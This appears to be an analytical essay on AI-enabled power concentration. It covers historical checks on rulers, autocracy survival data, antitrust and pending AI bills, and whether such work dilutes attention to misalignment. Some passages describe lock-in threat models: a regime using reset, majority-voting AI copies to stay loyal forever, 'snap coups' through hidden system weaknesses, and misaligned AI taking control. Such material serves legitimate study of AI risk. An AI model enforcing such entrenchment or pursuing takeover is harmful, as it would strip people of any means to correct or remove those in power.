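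## How concentrated power has been undone, and whether those ways would still work

If power concentration is an old problem, old remedies should work on it. Voters, strikers, rebels, rival states and courts have all brought down people whose power seemed secure. But each remedy depends on people contributing something, such as work that others can't do without or a willingness to disobey.

| Check | What people must contribute | Partial replacement | Full replacement |
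|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Votes, and officials and soldiers who accept the result | Works | Works only if the machines that run the state obey the winner |
| Strikes | Work that employers or rulers need | Works where machines can't yet do the job | Fails |
| Mass protest | Crowds, and police or soldiers who won't attack them | Works while people do the policing | Fails unless the machines refuse |
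| Splits among elites | Insiders who control something the ruler needs | Works, with fewer insiders | Works only among those who control AI, chips or weapons |
| A ruler's death | Successors who want something different | Works | Fails if AI keeps enforcing the ruler's aims |
| Foreign rivals | Foreign soldiers, workers and taxpayers | Works | Works without them, unless one state dominates |
| Antitrust | Investigators, judges and a company that obeys them | Works slowly | Works if the state can still make the company obey |
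| Taxation | Lawmakers willing to tax the rich, and officials to collect | Works | Works if the government still wants to share the money |
| Labor law | Employees to protect, and inspectors | Works for fewer people | Has almost nobody to protect |

Elections show why the last column has so many conditions. Voting doesn't depend on work, since a pensioner's ballot counts as much as a surgeon's, but removing a ruler who loses can be difficult. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia for 22 years, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. He left the next month, after troops from neighboring countries crossed the border and his own army chief declined to fight them.

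### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules that decide which group supplies the leaders, so it counts Iran under the shahs and Iran under the clerics as two regimes. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military juntas and regimes built around one man was eight. Leaders fell after about seven years on average, and the regime survived their fall about half the time.

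The fall of a dictator usually did not bring democracy. More than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes led to democratization.

If a regime's risk of collapse stays constant, a median life of 14 years implies a risk of about 5% a year. At that rate, fewer than one regime in a hundred would last a century. If AI removed four-fifths of the risk, the median would rise to 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Union lasted. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would have to cut its annual risk to 0.07%, one-seventieth of the historical level. AI could therefore make dictatorships last much longer by blocking some of the ways they fall, but to make one permanent, it would have to block nearly all of them.

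What follows a regime also depends on how it ends. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion, became democracies. Nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders did. Geddes and colleagues warn that other differences between the countries may explain part of this gap. Dictators who rule alone have reason not to negotiate, since 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power. A dictator with loyal machines would have even less reason to negotiate, because he would be less likely to lose power.

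### Why protest works less often than it did

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, compared 565 campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. The difference remained after allowing for the regime's type, repression and military strength.

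Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people, than violent ones, so soldiers, officials and business owners have more reasons to change sides. In Serbia in 2000, security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the army decided not to fire on crowds, and the prime minister fled the country.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns was as high as 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Chenoweth doubts that stronger or cleverer governments are the main reason, because observers tend to call a regime unshakable until the moment it falls. The campaigns themselves have become smaller. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010, which in a country of 50 million is a drop from 1.35 million people to 650,000. Organizers also came to rely on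 social media, which can bring out a crowd within days but also lets the police see who plans to attend.

These figures end in 2019, so chatbots can't have caused the decline. Chenoweth thinks movements have relied too much on marches and too little on general strikes and other refusals to cooperate, which put more pressure on a government. In February 2020, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong got the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China. The dependence argument applies to such strikes, because AI that replaced the workers would take away the tactic that protest movements most need to recover.

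### War, revolution, collapse and plague

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have nearly always come from four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilize whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. In Japan, the richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945. Inequality also fell peacefully in much of Latin America in the 2000s, though by much less.

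Some of these disasters made incomes more equal because the rich needed people, as English landowners did after the Black Death. If machines had done the farming, the plague would not have given the survivors more bargaining power.

War reduced concentrated power partly by raising taxes on the rich. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, fell to 25% by 1925, and reached 94% in 1944. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments imposed such rates because they were drafting ordinary men to fight, and voters thought the rich should sacrifice something too. A war fought by machines would not give voters that reason to tax the rich.

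The collapse of a state ruins the rich because they rely on its courts, police and offices to protect what they own. Collapse doesn't depend on anyone's labor, but owners with their own robot guards might survive it. Revolution can level wealth without spreading power. The Bolsheviks took the land and the banks from the rich and then built a dictatorship.

### The claim of lock-in

Hadshar fears a lock-in in which AI would protect a regime from revolt, succession and foreign rivals all at once. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this could happen, assuming AI can fully replace people.

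A regime that wanted to last would begin by preserving a record of its aims. An AI model that had learned a ruler's views in detail could answer unforeseen questions, which a written constitution can't do. Keeping copies in many places would protect the model from fires and earthquakes.

The regime would then use AI for all the work it needed to survive, so it would need no human supporters. The AI systems might change as they learned, so the regime could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and settle hard questions by majority vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simple version, in which a regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with new copies of one perfectly loyal model.

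Suppose a regime relies on copies of an AI, and each copy has a 1% chance of drifting away from the regime's aims. If three copies decide by majority vote and their chances of drifting are independent, the chance of a disloyal decision is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. But an argument that persuades one copy may persuade all of them, and in that case adding more copies doesn't reduce the risk.

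Finally, the regime would have to dominate the world so that it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival government. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, but they say much less about whether anyone would create one.

The philosopher William MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a dictator may not need to watch for rebellion if he can design subjects who all approve of him. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose their preferences. Parents or governments might one day choose children's preferences too.

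A ruler's death can end a dictatorship. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and expected him to preserve the Spanish dictatorship. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle it, and Spain held free elections in 1977. An AI system that kept to Franco's aims would have prevented this. But most dictators lose power before they die. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Death matters most for the few dictators who are secure enough to die in office, and AI would make such dictators more common.

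### Why lock-in might fail

Developers can't yet reliably control how AI behaves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that it would be harder still to make a behavior persist while AI systems design their successors. A ruler who fixed his AI's goals forever would also give up the ability to change them, even to correct a mistake. Many researchers consider that ability necessary for preventing accidents.

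This is a good reason for a ruler to hesitate, but it is less reassuring for the public. Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody learns to control advanced AI, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. They also note that a dominant regime could use slow and expensive safety methods, because no competitor would force it to hurry.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality keeps anyone's purpose fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it changes and "consistently rots." But companies and cities keep taking in new people with new ideas, and old software usually stops working because programmers have changed everything around it. A regime run by identical copies could avoid taking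 in newcomers. It could also keep its software working by halting technical progress, but then any rival that kept inventing would overtake it. Hanson's objection is therefore strong when there are several powers, but weaker when there is only one.

Powerful people might also turn on each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that a country that wins a race to build superhuman AI could face "snap coups", because whoever controls the system could overthrow the government. An engineer or a foreign hacker might gain control through a hidden weakness, so the country could change rulers often. But coups have mostly replaced one autocracy with another. Disputes among the powerful help the public mainly when the rivals need its support, and a coup leader who needed no soldiers would have even less reason to share power with the public.

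Estimates of the danger vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Stephen Clare, who wrote it, gave odds of about 1 in 30,000 that such a regime would control the whole world forever, according to David Althaus, who studies the risks from malevolent leaders. Althaus considers it much more likely that one will control a substantial part of humanity's future. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history.

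The case that AI could help a regime last several generations is much stronger than the case that it could help one last millions of years. One has to show only that AI would weaken strikes, mutinies and disputes over succession, not that an AI's aims would never change. Even a 70-year dictatorship may last the whole life of someone born under it.

### What antitrust can do, and how long it takes

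Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, in 1890. The government sued Standard Oil under it in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 parts. By then new competitors had reduced Standard's share of American oil refining from about 90% to less than 65%. The breakup divided control of the industry but did not reduce its owners' wealth. John D. Rockefeller kept shares in the successor companies and became richer as the shares rose in value.

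The case against Google's search monopoly took almost as long. The US government sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law. In September 2025 he banned Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He did not make Google sell Chrome or stop paying to be the default search engine, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

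Mehta's caution may have been right for search, but waiting for evidence can mean that a court rules after the market has changed. A court that acts earlier, though, may break up a company that was about to lose its lead anyway. AI agents' results on the Remote Labor Index show how much can change in little more than a year, so the technology would be very different by the end of a five-year case.

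Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, sees a more basic problem than speed. He argues that law judges people and companies, but an autonomous AI system is neither and doesn't fear punishment. He expects AI to escape the control of authoritarian governments as well as democratic ones. For most AI today, a court can give orders to the company that runs the system, as it would with a dangerous factory. Veitch's argument applies better to systems that no company runs, such as software agents that hold their own money on a blockchain, a shared record that no single operator controls.

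Another, more ordinary obstacle that Veitch cites is that governments buy surveillance and security systems from the technology companies they are supposed to regulate, and often prefer to keep the details secret. A company that supplied the AI for the army, the tax office and the courts would be much harder to break up than Standard Oil, which sold the government kerosene, because the government would need the AI company's help to carry out the breakup.

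### Proposed laws and company control

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

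Placing evaluators inside AI companies would do more to prevent power concentration than requiring approval before a model's release. A company that wanted to use its best model to gain power could keep it private, and a rule that applied only to releases wouldn't cover it. But a regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, who could use it to favor one company, so Congress and the courts would have to oversee it.

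Companies have also designed checks on themselves. Anthropic's founders control the general vote, but a separate trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares, as Fortune reported in October 2026. The founders lose their majority if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. This arrangement protects better against outside investors than against the founders and trustees misusing power together, because public shareholders have almost no say and the trust's powers can change.

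OpenAI's history shows how much such arrangements depend on employees. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. If AI had been doing their research, the board could have ignored them, and so could a chief executive who wanted to defy the board in a different dispute.

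Antitrust, taxation, labor law and the bills in Congress all depend on a state that answers to voters or has some other reason to restrain the powerful. Company charters need only courts that enforce contracts. Some autocracies have such courts, but they seldom rule against the ruler's friends. Strikes, mutinies and foreign armies can work against a government that ignores its voters, but strikes and mutinies depend on workers and soldiers whose work AI could take over.

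### When it pays to act early

The advantage of waiting is that a government learns whether it needs a rule before paying for it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one AI company will become powerful enough to do 100 units of harm. A rule that costs 3 units would have an 80% chance of preventing that harm if the government adopted it now, but only a 20% chance if it waited until the danger was obvious.

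| Choice | Expected cost of the rule | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait, and the rule works less well later | 0.3 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Wait, and the rule works just as well later | 0.3 | 2 | 2.3 |

Acting early is better in this example only because the remedy gets weaker over time. The continuity critique and the dependence argument therefore lead to different timetables. A government can wait for evidence if antitrust will work as well against an AI monopoly in 2040 as it did against Standard Oil. But if antitrust works only while the state can manage without the company, the government should act before it hands the army's software over to that company.

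Early action can also backfire. MacAskill suggests the world may need strong institutions to prevent a premature lock-in of values, but Hanson replies that a central power able to do this could cause the lock-in itself. The same objection applies to a single AI regulator or national AI project, but much less to measures that spread power out. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centers in several democracies, giving legislatures and auditors access to the best AI systems, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. A government can repeal a law more easily than it can take back a data center in another country. Whistleblower protections will work only while companies still have employees who know what is going on.

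## Whether adding these categories weakens work on AI risk

Early action against concentrated power takes money, staff and political attention, and some of these may come from work on misaligned AI. Supporters of the dilution critique start with this worry, but they also fear that "catastrophic risk" will lose its meaning, that AI safety will become a partisan cause, and that remedies for concentrated power will make other disasters more likely. These worries need separate answers, because a critic who is wrong about the definition of catastrophic risk could still be right that resources would be diverted.

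### What "catastrophic" should cover

Researchers don't use the word "existential" consistently. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk broadly to include extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization and a dystopia from which humanity can't recover. Swoboda and colleagues would use the term mainly for extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction.

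A definition limited to extinction is clear, but it leaves out some misalignment risks as well as political ones, because a misaligned AI might take control and let people live. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant gave humanity perhaps an 80% chance of surviving such a takeover beyond 2100, because keeping people alive would take almost none of the AI's resources. Another thought there were compelling arguments that everyone would die. If the first participant is right, an extinction-only definition leaves out much of the misalignment problem. And if permanent rule by an AI counts as a catastrophe, permanent rule by a dictator who owns the AI probably should too.

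In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much broader field, in which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and private concentration of power. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text containing them, so research on one problem may help solve the other. They also describe permanent political disempowerment as a larger version of harms that researchers already study, and want AI companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams.

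Some advocates of adding these categories expect the objection that work on catastrophes would then lose its priority. They answer that this work would have to compete on its merits, and they suspect it does not deserve to come first. This answer is unlikely to reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for separate problems.

Their proposal is a reasonable way to name a field, but it doesn't settle which harms are catastrophes. A hospital treats both sprained ankles and heart attacks, and its staff still decide whom to see first. Researchers can likewise share a field and keep a short list of the worst dangers.

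The list could also grow too long if it includes small harms because they add up. Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history." Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, objects that smaller social harms from AI could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that the political and social effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any news may respond badly to a pandemic.

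Both arguments are good reasons to study present harms. But almost any harm makes some disaster slightly more likely, so a list of every contributing cause would exclude very little. It is more useful to call such harms risk factors and reserve the list for the outcomes they might lead to.

### A test of severity and permanence

A political outcome could qualify for the list if it were both severe and permanent. Severe means that at least a large part of a country's population would die or lose every means of defending their lives and freedom. Permanent means that people could not repair the damage within a lifetime.

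| Example | Severity | Permanence | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company ties its model to its office software and doubles the price | Customers lose money | A court or a competitor could end it within years | No |
| An elected government uses AI to read messages, jails thousands of opponents and stays in power for 20 years | Many people lose their freedom | The government still needs soldiers and officials, who could refuse | No, but it is a risk factor |
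| A few people control an automated army and economy, and AI will carry out their aims after they die | Nearly everyone loses all means of defense | Nobody outside the group could reverse it | Yes |

The middle case is the hardest, because a short dictatorship can do permanent damage. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, between 1975 and 1979, and killed about a quarter of its people. If the government in the second row used its surveillance to carry out mass murder, it would belong on the list no matter how soon it fell.

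The third example would qualify even if the rulers were generous. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which AI makes everyone richer than today's richest people. Rulers in that future can't lose power, so they have less reason to torture dissidents. People could live very well, but only for as long as the rulers wanted them to. Someone who cares only about suffering might leave this case off the list.

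Gradual disempowerment qualifies if it leads to the same outcome, whether or not anyone planned it, and even if Tom Davidson is right that it isn't a separate risk. Ordinary inequality doesn't qualify, so the 2026 expert survey's single entry for concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits would have to be split in two.

The test's weakness is that someone has to judge in advance whether a change will be permanent. An advocate could call almost any trend irreversible, and nobody could prove otherwise for decades. Claims about misalignment have the same problem, since nobody has observed an AI takeover.

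### Where the money and people go

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-driven power concentration, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Open Philanthropy alone had given $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Even if the $4 million grew tenfold to $40 million, and all of it came out of the $336 million, safety research would lose about 12% of that amount.

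A newer source of money could count toward both causes. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can stay relevant in AI and help make it safe. Giving more countries a say would limit concentrated power, and the foundation also wants those countries to serve as independent evaluators of AI systems.

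Interest has grown faster than public funding. In February 2026, 16 people at a meeting on existential risk ranked the problems they would assign a highly capable person to work on. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. The survey's organizer warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He also estimated that misalignment still received ten to a hundred times as much money and labor. The careers site 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among its core problems, but puts gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse under "emerging priorities." This order could affect where its readers choose to work.

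Another longtermist asked in a 2026 post why so many colleagues had shifted their attention from extinction to power concentration, and gave several good reasons. AI models had turned out to understand human wishes fairly well, which made alignment look more promising. Progress had been steady enough for ambitious people to see what was coming and make plans, yet perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. The US government also seemed to respect the separation of powers less.

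But the writer suspected weaker reasons too. More people find concentrated power believable than extinction, so campaigners gain allies by emphasizing it. The writer also doubted that anyone could predictably change who holds power in the distant future, since the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. Preventing extinction has a more predictable long-term effect, because extinction would certainly be permanent.

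Whether moving people from one problem to another does harm depends partly on how many already work on each. Suppose 1,000 people work on misalignment and 30 on power concentration, and that within each field, every doubling in size adds the same amount of value. Moving ten people from misalignment to power concentration shrinks the first field by 1% and enlarges the second by a third. The move is worthwhile unless doubling the misalignment field is worth at least about 29 times as much as doubling the power concentration field.

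Some critics would accept a ratio that high, because they think nobody will be able to control a highly capable AI, whoever owns it. The worry about resources therefore depends mostly on how likely alignment is to fail, which can't be settled by defining "catastrophic". It also depends on whether the people and money would otherwise have gone to alignment research. A constitutional lawyer who starts to study AI-assisted coups was probably never going to study the inside of neural networks, but money a foundation spends on the lawyer's work is no longer available for alignment.

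### Whether one warning drowns out another

Public attention may also be limited. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about the harm AI does now or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

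In the first experiment, the existential warnings raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale, and their rating for present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, the warnings lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a 1-to-10 scale, which gives some support to the worry about distraction. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. The correction was needed because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of these would look significant by chance even if none were true.

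In these experiments, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, which is the reverse of the dilution critique's claim that talk of political harms makes people care less about misalignment. A reader pointed out this difference in the comments on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz that welcomed the results. A new experiment could test the critique by showing people news about an AI-assisted coup and then asking how much they worry about losing control of AI.

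The results also provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, so it can't attend to two risks at once as easily as a reader can.

Some evidence about institutions exists, but it too concerns the reverse worry. In August 2023, three months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The grant was more than twice the foundation's 2021 grant to the group. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

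Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since said he was wrong to think that such warnings distract. According to Mowshowitz's essay, Narayanan believes the distraction has not happened, either in individual opinions or among the groups that influence policy. He sees President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early case in which people worried about safety and people worried about ethics benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

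### When AI safety becomes a party issue

In 2024, Reed Albergotti reported that some people in the AI industry feared conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI" if the term included bias and content moderation. Anthony Aguirre told him, "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Mowshowitz thinks the fear came true. He wrote in 2025 that the word "safety" had become so unpopular with the US administration and many in Congress that it was hard to get them to listen to warnings about extinction.

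Power concentration is even more likely to divide people along party lines, because a warning about it usually implicates particular people. Warnings about technology billionaires appeal to some voters, and warnings about a particular president offend others. Campaigners can avoid some of this by proposing rules that don't depend on who is in office. For example, a law against training military AI to obey one official would bind presidents of both parties.

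Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile lists other ways such work could backfire. People who stand to gain from concentrated power might organize against it. A detailed account of how to seize power with AI might give someone the idea. If everyone believes others are planning to seize power, some may try to seize it first. She recommends calmer language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs," and work that a plotter would find hard to use, such as audits of AI models.

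Others think the field is already too careful about what it says. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) complains that people who fear extinction keep finding reasons to talk about something else. He started a campaign by the group ControlAI to brief lawmakers directly about superintelligence. Many experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and some recommended discussing "current issues" instead. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported the campaign.

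The figure shows that politicians will listen, but it is weaker evidence that they will act. A critic counted only about 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112, and doubted that AI takeover was among any member's five main issues. Alfour replied that the campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligence, also objects to raising other concerns in place of extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that audiences notice when a speaker's stated concern isn't the real one. He adds that a remedy for job loss or deepfakes won't stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to start with easier subjects.

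This is a strong argument against using power concentration as a polite way to bring up extinction. It doesn't apply to Hadshar, who openly worries about concentrated power itself.

Campaigners also disagree about whether to seek allies with other concerns. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would become an "omnicause" and drop extinction, its most important concern. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will write laws for whoever organizes, so people who stay out of politics will get nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction.

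McCoy is probably right that a larger movement would have more influence, but Leicht worries about how it would use that influence. A coalition could win a ban on new data centers near schools and a law on children's chatbots, and still leave a company free to train a dangerous model in secret.

Some people argue that the coalition can focus on the same few companies, whether its members fear biased software, dictatorship or extinction. They could all support disclosure, outside audits or slower development. The argument is less persuasive when the danger is a government. Someone who fears misalignment might welcome a single, carefully run national AI project, while someone who fears a dictator would try to prevent it.

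Leaving power concentration off the list of AI risks would not keep AI out of elections. Less than three weeks before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political action committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, a committee set up to oppose AI regulation, had launched with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the latest quarter.

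### When the remedies conflict

The dispute over a national AI project shows that a remedy for one danger can increase another. A single AI developer would have no competitor to race against, so it could be more careful. If only one organization had the most dangerous models, terrorists would also have fewer places to steal them from. Hadshar accepts that concentrated power could have these benefits, and that dominance by one country could remove the risk of war between great powers. One online critic of work on power concentration bet that most of the remedies it proposes would do more harm than good by spreading technology that nobody can yet defend against.

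Suppose each organization that holds a dangerous model has a 2% chance of letting someone use it to cause a disaster. Suppose also that the chance of one organization gaining unchecked power is 30% divided by the number of organizations that hold the model, and that the two dangers are independent.

| Organizations with the model | Disastrous misuse | Unchecked power | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
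| 1 | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 15 | 26% | 2% | 28% |

With these invented numbers, someone who considered only misuse would choose one organization, and someone who considered only power concentration would choose as many as possible. Either choice would roughly double the total risk compared with having four organizations.

A government can also check power without handing out more copies of the model. If legislators and auditors could inspect what the four organizations were doing, and this halved the danger of unchecked power, the total would fall to about 11%. Hadshar proposes this kind of access for cases where sharing a model widely would be unsafe. The audits she recommends would also make it harder for people and misaligned AI systems to tamper with the next model.

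Some ways of spreading power don't require the most capable AI. A 2026 report from the Decentralization Research Center, based on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI, found that chip manufacturing and the training of frontier models remain concentrated. Working alternatives exist elsewhere in the industry, and they don't depend on matching the best models. A town that runs a modest model on its own computers becomes less dependent on a large company without giving anyone a new weapon, though this does little to restrain whoever controls frontier models.

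Mowshowitz thinks the conflict is more serious than Hadshar does. He argues that people who fear centralized power often assume that developers can make AI do what its owners want, and propose remedies that would make misalignment harder to prevent. Hadshar replies that the struggle for sole control could make misalignment more likely, because rivals who expect to lose everything will take bigger risks. She thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would raise or lower the other risks overall.

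A ban on superintelligence until people know how to control and govern it would reduce both dangers, and one reader criticized Hadshar's profile for leaving it out. But an international agency enforcing the ban would need the power to inspect data centers and shut some down, so its members would have to prevent any one government from controlling it. If they designed the agency with only misalignment in mind, they might not include safeguards against such control.
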